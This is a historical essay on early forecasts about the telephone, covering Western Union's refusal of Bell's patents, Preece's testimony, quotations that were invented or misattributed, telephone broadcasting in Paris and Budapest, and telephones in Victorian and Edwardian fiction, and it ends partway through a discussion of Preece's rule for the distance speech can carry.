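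The writer recalled that the public had expected great things of the telephone, then heard it was only a scientific toy and gave up on it too soon. At the demonstration, a visitor asked the operator to "switch him on" to his own office and gave instructions to a clerk, who hurried off before his employer had finished speaking. From this the writer expected that short business calls would replace letters and wasted cab rides, and that the telephone would bring quicker calls to the fire brigade and better warnings of bad weather. Elderly men might run their affairs without going into town. One bystander said the telephone would "make the telegraph as obsolete as the Birmingham stage-coach", which the writer thought went a little too far.

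These are modest predictions, and nearly all of them came true for people who could afford a telephone. The writer based them on a quarter-mile line and a salesman's assurances about the rest. The forecast was good probably because it focused on errands, and anyone who had crossed London only to find someone not at home could judge how useful it would be to ask a quick question by telephone.

### What Orton was turning down

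William Orton of Western Union is the most famous doubter. American Heritage calls his refusal to buy Bell's patents for $100,000 "the worst decision in American business history". The refusal probably happened, but its details are poorly documented. *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder, 2002) cites letters by Hubbard that suggest talks with Western Union between October 1876 and December 1877. The letterbooks of Orton and his successor, Norvin Green, contain no mention of such talks before February 1878. David Malki, in Wondermark's *True Stuff*, traces the $100,000 price to a recollection by Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson, almost forty years later.

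Whatever the price, Orton had several reasons to say no. He ran a network that sold short written messages to businesses. By then Western Union could send four telegrams at once over one wire, while a telephone call occupied the whole wire. At the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876, Bell's apparatus carried speech in only one direction.

Range was another problem, and it was worst on Western Union's routes, where the poles carried many busy wires side by side. Bell told the London engineers that he had once talked to Watson over about 250 miles of telegraph line between New York and Boston. They had chosen a Sunday, when the neighbouring wires were quiet. When business opened on those wires, their signals leaked into the telephone, and conversation became "like talking through a storm". A small company stringing its own short lines across a town could avoid most of this interference.

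Orton also believed he could have a telephone without Bell. Western Union bought the rights of Elisha Gray, a Chicago electrician, and Amos Dolbear, a professor at Tufts College, who had both worked on telephones, and hired Edison to design a better one. Hochfelder estimates that the company spent about $1 million developing and buying telegraph and telephone patents during Orton's presidency. *Letter from James Adams to Thomas Alva Edison*, dated 4 March 1878, reports that Edison's telephone had worked over 220 miles, with much less interference than in New York, and that Orton had received an account of the tests. In *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to William Orton*, drafted that same month, Edison appealed to him to close the deal for the invention at once, which suggests that Orton did not think telephones worthless.

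Many accounts add that Orton refused out of hatred for Hubbard, who had campaigned for years for a rival to Western Union. Malki accepts this story, but Hochfelder's evidence is against it. Hubbard's papers show that the two men were friendly despite their professional quarrel, and Orton once invited Hubbard home to dinner.

Even Hubbard, who had been selling Bell's 1876 patent, wrote privately in January 1878 that he doubted whether anyone could make a valuable instrument under it, and that the useful features were in the 1877 patent. If Orton turned down the first patent before the second existed, he and Hubbard largely agreed about the first patent's practical value.

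The best criticism of Orton is that he could have bought the telephone without believing in it. A company that spent $1 million on patents could have paid a tenth of that to remove a legal risk. Instead, Western Union went into the telephone business with Edison's transmitter, which Hubbard admitted in his report was a serious obstacle until Bell's company found a better one. Bell's company sued in 1878, and the two sides settled in 1879 with a contract that gave Bell's company the telephone and left Western Union the telegraph. Hochfelder notes that historians have usually read the settlement as Western Union's admission that Bell's patents were sound, and have overlooked Western Union's claims to a strong position of its own. Jay Gould was also attacking Western Union's telegraph business in 1879.

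Bell's side also turned down an offer during this contest. In September and November 1878, people connected with Western Union proposed to take over the Chicago business and pay a royalty on each telephone. Hubbard's committee refused, calling the proposal "a substantial surrender of the north-west", and later lost a lot of money there. If the patents had failed in court, business writers might now tell this story instead.

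### Words per wire

Gray seems to have made a more precise objection than Orton. Popular Science Monthly printed part of a letter in which a prominent electrician told his attorney that Bell's talking telegraph was beautiful "as a scientific toy" but had "no commercial value". He argued that telegraphers could already send more over a wire in a given time than people could by talking. The magazine didn't name the writer, but said that he later claimed to have invented the telephone, which fits Gray. It gave the letter's date as both November 1876 and November 1877.

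Bell's advertising figures put the telephone and the telegraph fairly close in capacity. A telegraph wire carrying four telegrams at once handled 60 to 80 words a minute, and a telephone line handled 100 to 200. The real gap was probably smaller, because Bell had every reason to choose a slow telegrapher for the comparison and callers waste words on greetings and repetition. A telegraph wire could also stay busy all day with messages from strangers, while a private telephone line sat idle between calls.

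Gray may have been roughly right about words per wire, but that mattered mainly to the owner of a long, expensive wire. In a town, where lines were short and cheap, it hardly mattered. A subscriber cared how long it took to get an answer. Someone who sent a telegram had to write it, get it to an office and wait for a boy to bring the reply, and transmission took only a small part of that time.

Gray's letter is good evidence of what an expert really thought, because he wrote it privately to his own lawyer. He had also filed a notice of a similar invention on the day Bell applied for his patent, so if he had valued the telephone more highly in 1876, he would have had a strong reason to fight for it sooner.

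People with less knowledge doubted it too. Theodore Vail, who became the Bell company's general manager, put about $4,000 of savings into telephone stock and left a good job in the railway mail service. In American Heritage's *Thanks No Thanks Mr Bell*, a former colleague recalls that everyone in the office was worried about Vail's "sudden madness". The *Boston Times* joked that a man could now court a girl in China, and that mothers-in-law could send their voices around the globe. *The Building of the Business*, a chapter of Casson's 1910 history, rightly treats this as ridicule, but the editor had also described international calls without meaning to.

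### Preece and the errand boys

William Preece, electrician to the British Post Office, is quoted as saying that Americans needed the telephone but the British did not, because they had plenty of messenger boys. He said something like this in 1879, in answer to questions, though collections of bad predictions often date the remark to 1876.

Preece was speaking to a House of Commons committee on electric lighting, chaired by the chemist Lyon Playfair. Hansard's *Lighting by Electricity* records its appointment in the spring of 1879. Futility Closet's *Hello?* (2009) reprints the exchange of 2 May. A member asked whether the public would largely adopt the telephone, and Preece answered, "I think not." Asked whether it would take the same position in Britain as in America, he said he thought the American reports a little exaggerated, and that conditions there made such instruments more necessary.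 Britain, he said, had "a superabundance of messengers, errand boys, and things of that kind".

He knew the equipment well. The IET's *Edison's speaking telegraph* describes the notes he made on Edison's telephone in June 1877, and he told Bell about a successful conversation through sixty miles of cable between Dartmouth and Guernsey.

The point about messengers was economic, and the prices support it. *Troublesome telephony*, a study of the first British exchanges, reports that the youngest telegraph boys in London earned seven shillings a week, or £18 4s a year. Until 1891 an exchange subscription cost between £15 and £20 in most cities, and London subscribers paid the top rate. A boy therefore cost about the same as a telephone. He could also carry parcels and reach people who had no telephone, who made up almost the whole population in 1879.

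The telephones were not easy to use either, though Bell had assured the British investors that they required no skill. To make a call in 1881, a London subscriber had to press a button, wait for the operator to ring back, take the telephone off its hook, give the number, hang up, and wait for another ring. Clifford Dunn, a solicitor in Leeds, complained that he could visit nine out of ten of his contacts in less time than it took to telephone them, and gave up his subscription.

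Preece's first answer was eventually wrong, because the British public did adopt the telephone, but his second remained true for decades. Counts made between 1889 and 1892 found about 34,000 subscribers' lines on the company exchanges in Britain, while the United States had 250,000 telephones in 1886. According to Hansard, the Duke of Marlborough told the House of Lords in March 1890 that "the telephone as a system hardly exists yet in this country". He soon had a telephone company of his own to promote. In 1922 Thayer could still boast that Great Britain had fewer telephones than Greater New York.

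The Post Office, Preece's employer, helped make his forecast come true. Within months of his testimony, it began legal action against the telephone companies to protect its telegraph monopoly. A court ruled in December 1880 that a telephone was legally a telegraph. The Post Office then sold the companies licences, but it confined each exchange to a radius of a few miles, took a tenth of the companies' receipts, and forbade them to open public call offices for non-subscribers. It relaxed the limits on area and call offices in 1884, but London had no telephone line to Birmingham until July 1890. Nobody can say how many telephones Britain would have had without these rules. *Troublesome telephony* argues that official delay is only part of the explanation, because many people who tried the telephone, or considered it, had good reasons not to want one.

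### Quotations that nobody said

The most damaging statement attributed to Western Union is a committee report that the company never wrote. In the usual version, a committee examines Bell's offer in 1876 and calls the plan to put telephones in every city "idiotic on the face of it". It asks why anyone would use a telephone when a messenger could take a written message to the telegraph office. It also calls Hubbard's predictions "wild-eyed imagination" and the telephone "hardly more than a toy".

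Malki found no trace of the report in newspapers from 1876 to 1900, or of its wording in documents up to 1950. He was following up three articles on the puzzle by Phil Lapsley, a historian of telephone hacking. The earliest known printing is in a 1968 column by an engineer, Richard Levine, for a journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. In 2011 Levine told Lapsley that he had combined two versions already circulating among engineers in the Boston area. One hung in a frame on an office wall and the other came from the files of an MIT professor who taught a course on telephone systems in the 1950s, but nobody knows where either version originated.

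Many versions of the report also mistakenly address it to Chauncey Depew as president of Western Union. Orton was president in 1876, and Depew, a railway lawyer, joined the company's board only in 1881.

Depew did turn down a share in the telephone, which may be how his name got into the story. In his 1924 memoir he recalled that Hubbard had offered him a sixth of the invention for $10,000, which would value the whole at $60,000, well below the famous $100,000. He consulted Orton, who told him that the device was a toy and that Western Union already owned a better patent. When Hubbard nearly changed Depew's mind, Orton called at Depew's house that evening to talk him out of it again. Depew was recalling conversations from almost fifty years before, and he told them as a good story against himself. Still, the Orton he describes is shrewder than the foolish committee in the story, since he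 warned that if the telephone worked, Western Union would take it away from Bell.

In *The marriage that almost was*, written for the telephone's centenary, Wolff (1976) questioned the legend and concluded that Western Union's behaviour "wasn't so ridiculous after all". The fake report continued to spread, and Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *This 'telephone' device is of no value* (2019) presents a shorter, ruder version of it as real.

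President Rutherford B. Hayes supposedly said of the telephone, "It's a great invention, but who would ever want to use one?" President Barack Obama repeated the quotation in a speech in March 2012, when he accused opponents of his energy policy of looking backward. James reported in *Obama Spreads (Tele)Phony Story About Long-Dead President* that Glenn Kessler of the *Washington Post* had found the story almost certainly false. Hayes was an early and enthusiastic user of the telephone.

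| Remark | Earliest known source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A beautiful toy with "no commercial value" (probably Gray) | A private letter of 1876 or 1877 | Probably genuine |
| The telephone is a toy (Orton) | A book of 1884 by George Prescott | Possible, but first recorded after Orton's death |
| Britain has enough messengers (Preece) | Parliamentary evidence, May 1879 | Genuine, but often shortened and misdated |
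| "Idiotic on the face of it" (a Western Union committee) | A column of 1968 | Invented |
| "Who would ever want to use one?" (Hayes) | None from his lifetime | Apocryphal, and contrary to what he did |

For the "toy" remark, Hochfelder cites Prescott's book, which was published twenty-six years before Casson's account. The book still isn't a source from the time, since it appeared after Orton died in 1878.

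Fakes like these make failed pessimistic predictions seem more common than they were. The committee report, Orton's "toy" and Depew's regret all concern one man's opinion of the telephone. Listing them separately counts one decision as three failed predictions, and adding Hayes counts a supporter of the telephone as an opponent.

They also change the explanation for Western Union's loss. The invented committee is arrogant and incurious, so the moral is that experts sneer at new things and a wise manager should ignore them. In fact, Western Union tested telephones over hundreds of miles, hired the best-known inventor in the country and opened exchanges. It lost because it had backed the wrong patents, a mistake Orton would not have avoided just by being less dismissive of new things.

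An invented doubter also tends to reject exactly the feature that later succeeded. The committee attacks telephones "in every city" and the idea that people might prefer them to messengers, as if its members already knew how the telephone would be used. Genuine doubters usually object to a problem they have encountered, such as noise on the line or the price of a subscription, and engineers may later fix it without making the doubters look foolish.

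### What Hubbard and Orton wanted

Hubbard was a lawyer and knew much less about electricity than Orton, who had a staff of electricians and a national network to test equipment on. Both men knew that Bell's telephone was weak over long distances. Both had also seen many wires run to a central office, as in the district telegraph company allied with Western Union. Hubbard probably foresaw the telephone network because of what he was trying to sell.

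Orton could judge the telephone by what it would add to Western Union's existing lines, which earned money from telegrams. On a busy line between cities, it would add very little. The customers he knew best were firms that sent short messages about prices and orders, and telegrams already suited them. Putting a telephone in every house would have meant building a second network, in streets where the company had no wires, for people who had seldom sent a telegram.

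Hubbard's company owned almost nothing but patents. It leased telephones for about $10 a year and kept roughly half of that, so it could become large only if many people wanted one. Local investors paid for the poles and wires everywhere except in Chicago. Each new exchange therefore brought in rent at little cost to the company, and Hubbard could imagine exchanges in towns that Orton would have found unprofitable. Hubbard had also spent years arguing that telegrams should be cheap enough for ordinary people, so he was already looking for a service that families could use when he considered the telephone.

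Some people at Western Union could see what Hubbard saw. By Hubbard's own account, Bell's company was only three months ahead in introducing exchanges, and Western Union was soon competing for subscribers in New York, Philadelphia, Buffalo and Chicago. Americans would almost certainly have had telephone exchanges whichever company won. The historian Christopher Beauchamp, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Telephone's Rise Was Shaped by Courts and Lobbying, Not Just Wires*, thinks the winner still mattered, because Western Union's exit let the telephone develop separately from the telegraph. In Britain, where the owner of the telegraphs also controlled the licences, exchanges grew more slowly.

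Orton had little time to change his mind, since he died in the year the first exchange opened. Hubbard lived to see the system spread, but by the time he wrote that anyone should be able to talk to anyone in the country, the company's directors had taken control of its spending from his committee.

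## Broadcasting, pictures and world conversation in services and fiction, 1863 to 1909

Hubbard wanted anyone in the country to be able to talk to anyone else. Many other people who heard a telephone in its first years expected it to bring them concerts, plays, sermons and news, much as radio did later. Companies in Paris, Budapest and London sold telephone broadcasting, which sent one programme by wire to many listeners at once, for decades. Novelists and cartoonists imagined telephones that also carried moving pictures and connected the whole world.

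### Why people expected programmes

The idea of piped music predated the telephone. In the early 1820s Charles Wheatstone, who later patented the dial telegraph, hung a lyre from a ceiling by a wire connected to a hidden piano, so that the lyre seemed to play by itself. Bratishenko, in *Musical Wires The Théâtrophone*, quotes speculation in a London magazine of 1821 that people in taverns across the city might "ere long" hear the opera during the performance. In 1848 a writer in *Punch* joked about supplying homes with the soprano Jenny Lind as easily as with soft water.

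Bell's publicity encouraged the same hope. He impressed the judges at Philadelphia in June 1876 with Hamlet's soliloquy, as American Heritage notes, and an organist in Boston played "Yankee Doodle" for the first telephone transmission to New York. A performance suited equipment that carried sound one way to a hall full of people. It also suited a service with few customers, since a subscriber could enjoy a concert however few others had subscribed.

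### Theatres by wire in Paris

At the Paris electrical exhibition of 1881, Clément Ader let visitors listen to the Opéra for about five minutes each. Scientific American Supplement's *The Theatrophone* (1895) describes the arrangement. Microphones stood on rubber in front of the footlights, on both sides of the prompter's box. Each visitor held two receivers, one connected to a microphone on the left and the other to a microphone on the right. As a singer crossed the stage, the voice grew louder in one ear and softer in the other, an early form of stereo.

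Two engineers, Marinovitch and Szarvady, turned the exhibit into a business, the Compagnie du Théâtrophone, in 1889. Wires ran from the theatres to its basement office near the Opéra, and from there to coin-operated boxes in hotels and cafés and to the public telephone exchange, through which people could listen at home. Home subscribers asked for a theatre and could switch to another as often as they liked during the evening.

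A customer at a public box paid fifty centimes for five minutes or a franc for ten. The falling coin closed the circuit, and a mechanism later dropped the coin into the cash box and cut off the sound. A dial showed which theatre was on the line. When the operator changed the programme, she turned a crank that moved every dial on that line. If all the theatres had an interval at once, a pianist near the office played instead.

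Home use of the théâtrophone cost 180 francs a year in 1893, plus 15 francs for each use, according to Van Drie (2015) in *Hearing through the théâtrophone*. Someone who listened once a week would have paid 960 francs a year, or about £38. Bratishenko counts roughly a hundred public boxes by 1892. The sound was poor. Marcel Proust subscribed in 1911 but seldom used the service, except for Wagner operas that he knew almost by heart. He once listened appreciatively to a vague rumbling during Debussy's *Pelléas et Mélisande* before realising that it was the interval.

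In May 1891 the Paris correspondent of The Times reported in *The Theatrophone* that some people had expected the service to empty the theatres, but that listeners wanted to see what they had heard. He expected people to listen to parliamentary debates at their own firesides, and said that a spoken daily newspaper was about to begin, between one and two in the morning. The Electrical Review had described a similar plan the year before, with five minutes of news at intervals. Within two years Budapest had a spoken newspaper.

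### The newspaper that shouted

Tivadar Puskás, a Hungarian who had worked with Edison, opened the Telefon Hírmondó, or "telephone news-teller", in February 1893 and died a month later. About sixty people subscribed at first, listening over ordinary telephone lines until the company put up its own.

In *The Telephone Newspaper*, the American visitor Denison (1901) described a newspaper office without a printing works. Reporters wrote their items in ink and an editor signed them. A small hand press made a few copies, one for the files and another to cut into strips. Readers with powerful voices, called stentors, shouted the text on the strips into a pair of microphones, usually for ten minutes at a time. A main wire ran to each of the city's twenty-seven districts and branched to the houses, where each subscriber had two earpieces.

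Fitz-Gerald (1907), in *A Telephone Newspaper*, copied out a typical day:

| Time | Programme |
|---|---|
| 9.00 | Exact time |
| 9.30 to noon | Foreign news, share prices, a summary of the daily papers, theatre, sport, parliament |
| Noon to 1.00 | Exact time, the latest news, midday share prices |
| 1.00 to 2.00 | The most interesting news of the morning again |
| 2.00 to 4.30 | Telegrams, parliament, law courts, weather, fashion, more share prices |
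| 4.30 to 6.30 | Regimental bands |
| 7.00 to 9.30 | Opera, with prices from New York and other exchanges after the first act |

Subscribers had the timetable on the wall, so they could put the earpieces down until something that interested them came on. An alarm rang in every subscriber's house for a disaster or a war. Denison thought the news came through very well but that music "still leaves something to be desired". Bratishenko argues, by contrast, that music came through early telephones better than speech because it was louder and poor sound harmed it less. Budapest used trained readers, which may explain why Denison found the news clearer.

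The service cost 18 florins a year, or about $7.50, while an ordinary telephone in the city cost 150 florins. Denison reported 6,200 subscribers, whose fees would have come to 9,300 florins a month. Reported monthly expenses were 9,000 to 10,000 florins, so subscriptions roughly covered them. Advertisements cost one florin for twelve seconds, and a little over two hours of them a month would have covered any shortfall.

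The subscriber figures are uncertain. Harper's Weekly reported 6,000 subscribers in September 1895, though another count for that year gives 4,915. Fitz-Gerald reported more than 15,000 homes in 1907. The Logansport Daily Reporter's *World to Get News by Phone* (1909) gave 160,000 in a story about an American company that hoped to copy the service.

### Mee's Pleasure Telephone

The British journalist Arthur Mee wrote in *The Pleasure Telephone* (*Strand Magazine*, September 1898) that the Budapest system was coming to London. He predicted that the telephone would be indispensable to English social life before the twentieth century began. Builders would install it in houses as they did gas. At a penny a day it would be "so cheap that not to have it would be absurd", and the poor would look forward to a fashionable concert as eagerly as the rich. People would follow cricket without risking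 sunstroke and hear ministers speak from their armchairs at home. Mee also thought it likely that telephones would soon carry pictures.

He did consider some objections. A subscriber could not hold a receiver to his ear all day, but the timetable told him when to listen. Budapest's newspapers had boycotted the service at first, then found that a brief spoken item made people want the full printed story. Talbot (1903), in *A Telephone Newspaper*, reported the same change and forecast that news everywhere would soon travel this way. Talbot is not a very careful witness, since he wrote that the service began "two or three years ago", when it was ten years old.

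Mee seems to have relied on old press reports, since his figures of 6,000 listeners and 168 miles of wire match those in *Harper's Weekly* three years earlier. He did not mention that Londoners could already hear theatres and churches through a service called the Electrophone. In late August, *Music, Singing and Dialogues Brought Direct to Your Bedside by Wire* in the San Francisco Call had described the service at length, including a microphone in a box disguised as a Bible. The Electrophone cost about $50 a year on top of $50 for the telephone, far more than the artisans Mee had in mind could afford. According to Bratishenko, it had 600 subscribers in 1906 and 2,000 in 1923, two years before the company closed.

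The cheap London service apparently never opened. Denison expected one in America soon, and the Budapest editor told Fitz-Gerald that New York, Chicago and other cities might each have their own before long. American companies tried, but only two reached paying customers, in Newark and in Portland, Oregon, and each closed within about a year.

### Why it stayed small, and what radio changed

Budapest's service lasted for half a century, which shows that the idea could work. It did not spread because nobody could amplify the sound properly until electronic valves became available in the 1910s. A microphone produces limited power, which is divided among its receivers. Each of Ader's microphones could supply eight. Mee repeated the inventor's claim that one man's voice could reach all six million Londoners, which at Ader's rate would have taken 750,000 microphones. Budapest supplied far more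 receivers per microphone because its announcers shouted and a patented device strengthened the current, but it served only one city.

Wire was the other difficulty. Denison's figures work out to about 90 metres of wire per subscriber, and Fitz-Gerald's to nearly 120. If both men were right, growth had not made each new customer any cheaper to connect. A radio station spends nothing extra when another listener tunes in, because the listener buys the receiver and nobody has to run a wire to the house.

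The British Broadcasting Company began in November 1922 with a licence fee of ten shillings a year, a third of Mee's price, though listeners also had to buy or build a set. By 1939 nearly nine million households held licences. Mee was right about the programmes and the low price, and right that the service would reach cottages, but he was wrong about the wire and more than twenty years too early. He deserves more credit for predicting broadcasting than Bennett does for predicting the internet's effect on newspapers, because Bennett's reasoning had failed for the telegraph, while radio was cheap for the main reason Mee gave, that a large audience could share the cost of a single performance.

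Radio did not immediately replace the wired services. The Budapest company won the right to open the city's first radio station, in December 1925, and then used its network mainly to relay the station's programmes. It had about 91,000 subscribers by 1930, and the service ended when the Second World War destroyed the wires. The New Orleans Times-Picayune's *The Theatrophone* (1929) reported a revival of the Paris service, with a loudspeaker, and credited radio with teaching people to stay at home for their entertainment. Bratishenko dates the closure in Paris to 1932, though Van Drie found a letter of February 1935 about one of the Paris company's unpaid bills.

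### Pictures by wire, 1863 to 1883

Jules Verne wrote *Paris in the Twentieth Century* in 1863 and set it in 1960. His publisher rejected it, and it first appeared in 1994. In the novel, businessmen use a photographic telegraph to send exact copies of documents and sign contracts from thousands of miles away, while dials at the stock exchange show prices from other cities. Verne was extending a real machine, Giovanni Caselli's pantelegraph, which went into service between Paris and Lyon in 1865. Its stylus moved line by line across a metal sheet bearing a message in insulating ink. At the far end, a second stylus swung in time with the first and stained the same marks on treated paper. Bankers and engineers who have no use for poets dominate Verne's Paris, yet a clerk at the hero's bank still copies the accounts into an enormous ledger by hand.

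The idea of sending moving pictures came up soon after the telephone. Kate Field, an American journalist who publicised Bell's invention in London, predicted in 1878 that two people talking hundreds of miles apart "will actually see each other". Elon University takes the remark from Robert Bruce's biography of Bell, written about a century later, so its wording is second-hand. Field still clearly predicted what the technology would do, but she gave no date.

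Kate Field had some reason for hope. Engineers had known since 1873 that the element selenium conducts electricity better in the light, so changes in brightness could vary a current, as a voice did in a telephone. But a voice has only one air pressure to transmit at any instant, while a picture has thousands of points, each with its own brightness. To send them all down one wire, an inventor had to scan them in turn, as Caselli did, but fast enough for the eye to see movement. Even a crude picture of 100 by 100 points, sent ten times a second, needs 100,000 values a second, well over ten times what a telephone line could carry.

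George du Maurier's drawing for *Punch's Almanack for 1879* shows a couple at home in London watching their children play lawn tennis in Ceylon on a wide screen above the bedroom mantelpiece. They talk to the children through speaking tubes. The father asks his daughter Beatrice to come closer so that he can whisper, then asks about a charming young lady in the game. Beatrice promises to introduce them. The device allows conversation across several thousand miles but changes nothing else about this well-off family with children in the colonies.

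The French illustrator Albert Robida imagined more uses for the screen in *Le Vingtième Siècle* (1883), a comic novel set in 1952. Van Drie considers Robida's telephonoscope the best-known of the fantasies inspired by listening to theatre by wire. People use it to watch plays at home and talk face to face, and a crowd in Paris follows distant fighting on a huge screen outside a newspaper office. The heroine has to choose a career and tries law, politics and journalism in turn. Robida meant the professional women partly as a joke, but by 1952 Frenchwomen had been able to practise as barristers for half a century and to vote for eight years.

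### Bellamy's concerts and the Vernes' newspaper

In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), a Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000, when the nation owns all industry and every citizen draws an equal income. His hostess presses a button and a waltz plays. Telephone wires connect subscribers' houses to several music halls, where relays of musicians play four different programmes day and night. A popular preacher also reaches audiences of up to 150,000 by telephone. Bellamy has all the music played live, although Edison had invented the phonograph in 1877.

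In Edward Bellamy's sequel, *Equality* (1897), people can see distant places as well as hear them, even a polar observer's hut. American Heritage quotes the line "You stay at home and send your eyes and ears abroad for you". Women in the novel work at most trades and have their own incomes.

Journalists exaggerated what Bellamy had written. Pearson's Magazine (1901) credited him with dreaming of a speaking newspaper, which Budapest had now "actually realised", and Fitz-Gerald placed the idea in *Looking Backward*. In that novel, telephones bring music and sermons, but newspapers are still on paper.

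*In the year 2889* describes a spoken newspaper. The story was published under Jules Verne's name in February 1889, but his son Michel probably wrote most of it. Fitz Napoleon Smith owns the *Earth Chronicle*, which has 85 million subscribers. Every morning 1,500 reporters tell them the news by telephone and show them pictures of it. Subscribers can choose which editors to listen to, or have a phonograph record the news for later. The story calls these reports "interesting conversations", although there is only one reporter for about every 57,000 subscribers.

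Smith also has a phonotelephote, which lets him see his wife in Paris, and the couple have arranged to eat breakfast opposite each other's images. He first switches it on while she is asleep and watches her murmur his name without her knowledge, which nobody in the story minds. A machine dresses Smith and tubes deliver his meals, but a coachman drives his flying carriage. Mrs Smith, a "professional beauty", misses breakfast because she has lost track of time at her dressmaker's. The network has made Smith something like a king, and ambassadors queue for his approval.

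### Twain's prisoner and Forster's Machine

Mark Twain's 1898 story *From The 'London Times' of 1904* features a telelectroscope, named after a real project by Jan Szczepanik, an inventor Twain knew in Vienna. Szczepanik is also a character in the story. An American officer, Clayton, tells the inventor's financial backer that the device will never do "a farthing's worth of real service for any human being", and Clayton and Szczepanik are soon fighting. Clayton is a fictional example of the kind of doubter who appears in later legends about the telephone.

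By the end of 1901 the telelectroscope works with every telephone system in the world, and Clayton is in prison for Szczepanik's murder. At night he calls up Yedo, Hong Kong and Melbourne to watch and talk to people there. On the morning of his execution he asks for Peking because he wants to see the sun, and finds a coronation in progress. Minutes later the narrator looks into the instrument, sees Szczepanik alive in the crowd, and stops the hanging. A messenger in Peking then has to go on foot to bring Szczepanik to the instrument.

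The Supreme Court hangs Clayton anyway, though everyone in the story can see the supposed victim and talk to him. French judges had refused to reverse the conviction of Alfred Dreyfus, an innocent army officer, and the American justices likewise decide that verdicts are permanent. Twain's joke is a better forecast of the effects of communication than the promises that the Atlantic cable would end war, because he saw that people may have the facts and still not act on them.

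E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) puts nearly all these devices into one room. Vashti lives alone underground, as everyone does, and presses buttons for food, music and literature. She knows several thousand people but rarely meets them. She lectures on Australian music from her armchair to listeners in their own rooms. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, appears on a round plate she holds. He wants her to visit because the picture does not show the finer expressions of his face.

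Forster's story has no servants, and a Central Committee is in charge. People come to worship the Machine, and no one understands the whole of it any more. When its repair system begins to fail, they get used to the faults, and when the Machine stops, they die. Earlier writers had mostly asked what such a network would let people do, while Forster was concerned with what would happen once they could do nothing without it.

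### What the writers got right, and what they left alone

The writers were better than most engineers and company presidents at guessing what people would enjoy. Orton thought about telegrams between firms and Preece about errands, while Du Maurier imagined a father gossiping over a tennis match and Twain imagined a lonely man looking at foreign streets for company. People now use video calls and cameras for such things. Engineers had good reason to be more cautious, since they would have had to build the picture telephone, and none of these stories contained a usable design. The Vernes mention only "sensitive mirrors connected by wires."

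Most authors kept servants in their stories unless they were deliberately redesigning society, as Bellamy and Forster were. A maid, for example, finds the body in Clayton's cellar. Women mostly waited at the other end of the line, except in Bellamy, Forster and Robida, who was partly joking. Authors and readers shared these habits, so they probably found them hard to notice. A coachman in a flying carriage seemed natural to people who had never seen a private vehicle without one.

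Nearly every writer also assumed a powerful centre, such as Smith's newspaper, Bellamy's nation or Forster's Committee. The assumption was understandable, because every telephone wire they knew of ran to a central office. Budapest's news-teller had to send its scripts to the public prosecutor and the police three times a day, and its editor told Fitz-Gerald that the staff toned down or left out anything objectionable in a home. Vashti's lecture is one of the few cases in which an ordinary user addresses an audience of strangers. Odoevsky's households, which produced their own newspapers, had come close seventy years earlier.

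### Whether a story counts as a forecast

Most of these works contain no predictions, since a novelist does not claim that the events in a novel will happen, and the writers risked nothing by being wrong. Du Maurier was making fun of Edison's reputation for miracles, and the same almanac showed anti-gravity underwear as an imaginary Edison invention. Forster later described his story as a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's heavens, which makes it an argument against other people's hopes.

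Bellamy is the exception, because he added a postscript saying that he intended his book "in all seriousness, as a forecast", and readers treated it as one. The *San Francisco Call* announced that part of it had come true, and Mee opened his own forecast with a long quotation from the book. Bellamy's concerts can therefore be judged as a prediction, like Mee's, and they were about as accurate. He was right that people would have music on demand at home, but wrong that it would come from a live orchestra over telephone wires. He was also wrong in forecasting a nation without private industry by 2000.

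The other stories still show what people could imagine. *Punch* had no reason to print a joke its readers wouldn't understand, so by the end of 1878 a middle-class family in London could evidently understand the idea of a video call. Failing to predict video calls therefore can't be excused on the grounds that nobody could have thought of them, though the joke doesn't show that du Maurier expected them.

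This also limits the claim in Open Culture's *Mark Twain Predicts the Internet in 1898* (2026). Twain's prisoner can look at distant places and talk to people there, which resembles a video call or a public webcam. But he can't search for anything, leave a message or publish, and he has to ask an operator for each city. Any credit given to the Vernes for predicting the video call should be weighed against the rest of their story, in which astronomers receive news of a revolution on Mars and discuss turning the Moon around to see whether anybody lives on the far side.

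## Engineers on distance, automatic switching and wireless, 1887 to 1901

Engineers planning real lines had to know how much copper to buy, a question Twain could ignore when he had his prisoner talk to Peking. They usually took a rule that worked on existing lines and applied it to a longer one. In the telephone's first years most people assumed, without giving a reason, that calls would stay within a city. By 1887 companies were selling calls between cities, and engineers wanted to know how far a line could carry intelligible speech.

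### Preece's rule

William Preece, the Post Office electrician who had told Parliament about errand boys, presented *On the limiting distance of speech by telephone* to the Royal Society in March 1887. He wrote that the law for speech on land lines was "just the same" as the law for the number of currents a submarine cable could carry in a second. He was applying Thomson's theory of cables, in which the delay grows with total resistance multiplied by total capacitance. His experimental evidence dated from 1853, twenty-three years before Bell's telephone.

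Preece wrote K for a line's total capacitance in microfarads and R for its total resistance in ohms. Wetzler, in *Engineering details of the New York-Chicago long-distance telephone line*, a trade-journal article, called the resulting scale the most commonly accepted rule for telephone lines:

| K × R | Speech |
|---|---|
| 2,500 or less | Perfect |
| 5,000 | Excellent |
| 7,500 | Very good |
| 10,000 | Good |
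| 12,500 | Possible |
| 15,000 | Impossible |

The product K × R grows with the square of the length, as with Thomson's cables. The copper wire that the American long-distance company chose for its Chicago line had a resistance of 2.06 ohms a mile and a capacitance of 0.0158 microfarads a mile. For 100 miles, K × R is about 325, which should give perfect speech. For 1,000 miles, roughly the distance from New York to Chicago, it is about 32,500. The product reaches Preece's limit of 15,000 at about 680 miles, so by his rule the wire could not carry speech between the two cities.

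Wetzler calculated that the rule called for a thicker copper wire weighing nearly 2,200 pounds a mile, while the company's wire weighed 435. A pair of wires 1,000 miles long would therefore need nearly 4.4 million pounds of copper instead of 870,000.

This was a forecast of function, with a number that anyone with a long enough wire could test. Preece's own line from London to Paris, which opened in 1891, was one of the first to perform better than forecast. *The London Paris Telephone* gives its length as 311 miles and its K × R as 7,359, so Preece expected very good speech. The line turned out "much better than it ought to have been". People talked through Paris to Brussels and even, with difficulty, to Marseilles, more than 900 miles from London.

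Preece responded by replacing K in the formula with K − M, where M stood for a helpful interaction between the currents in the two wires. He chose a value of M that roughly halved the capacitance, but he had no independent measurement of it. The new formula therefore explained the Paris line, but there was little reason to trust it for other lines.

American engineers already knew that the rule failed on long lines. They had joined up circuits of different lengths and listened:

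| Miles | K × R | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| 650 | 31,000 | Excellent |
| 750 | 45,000 | Good |
| 885 | 62,000 | Poor |
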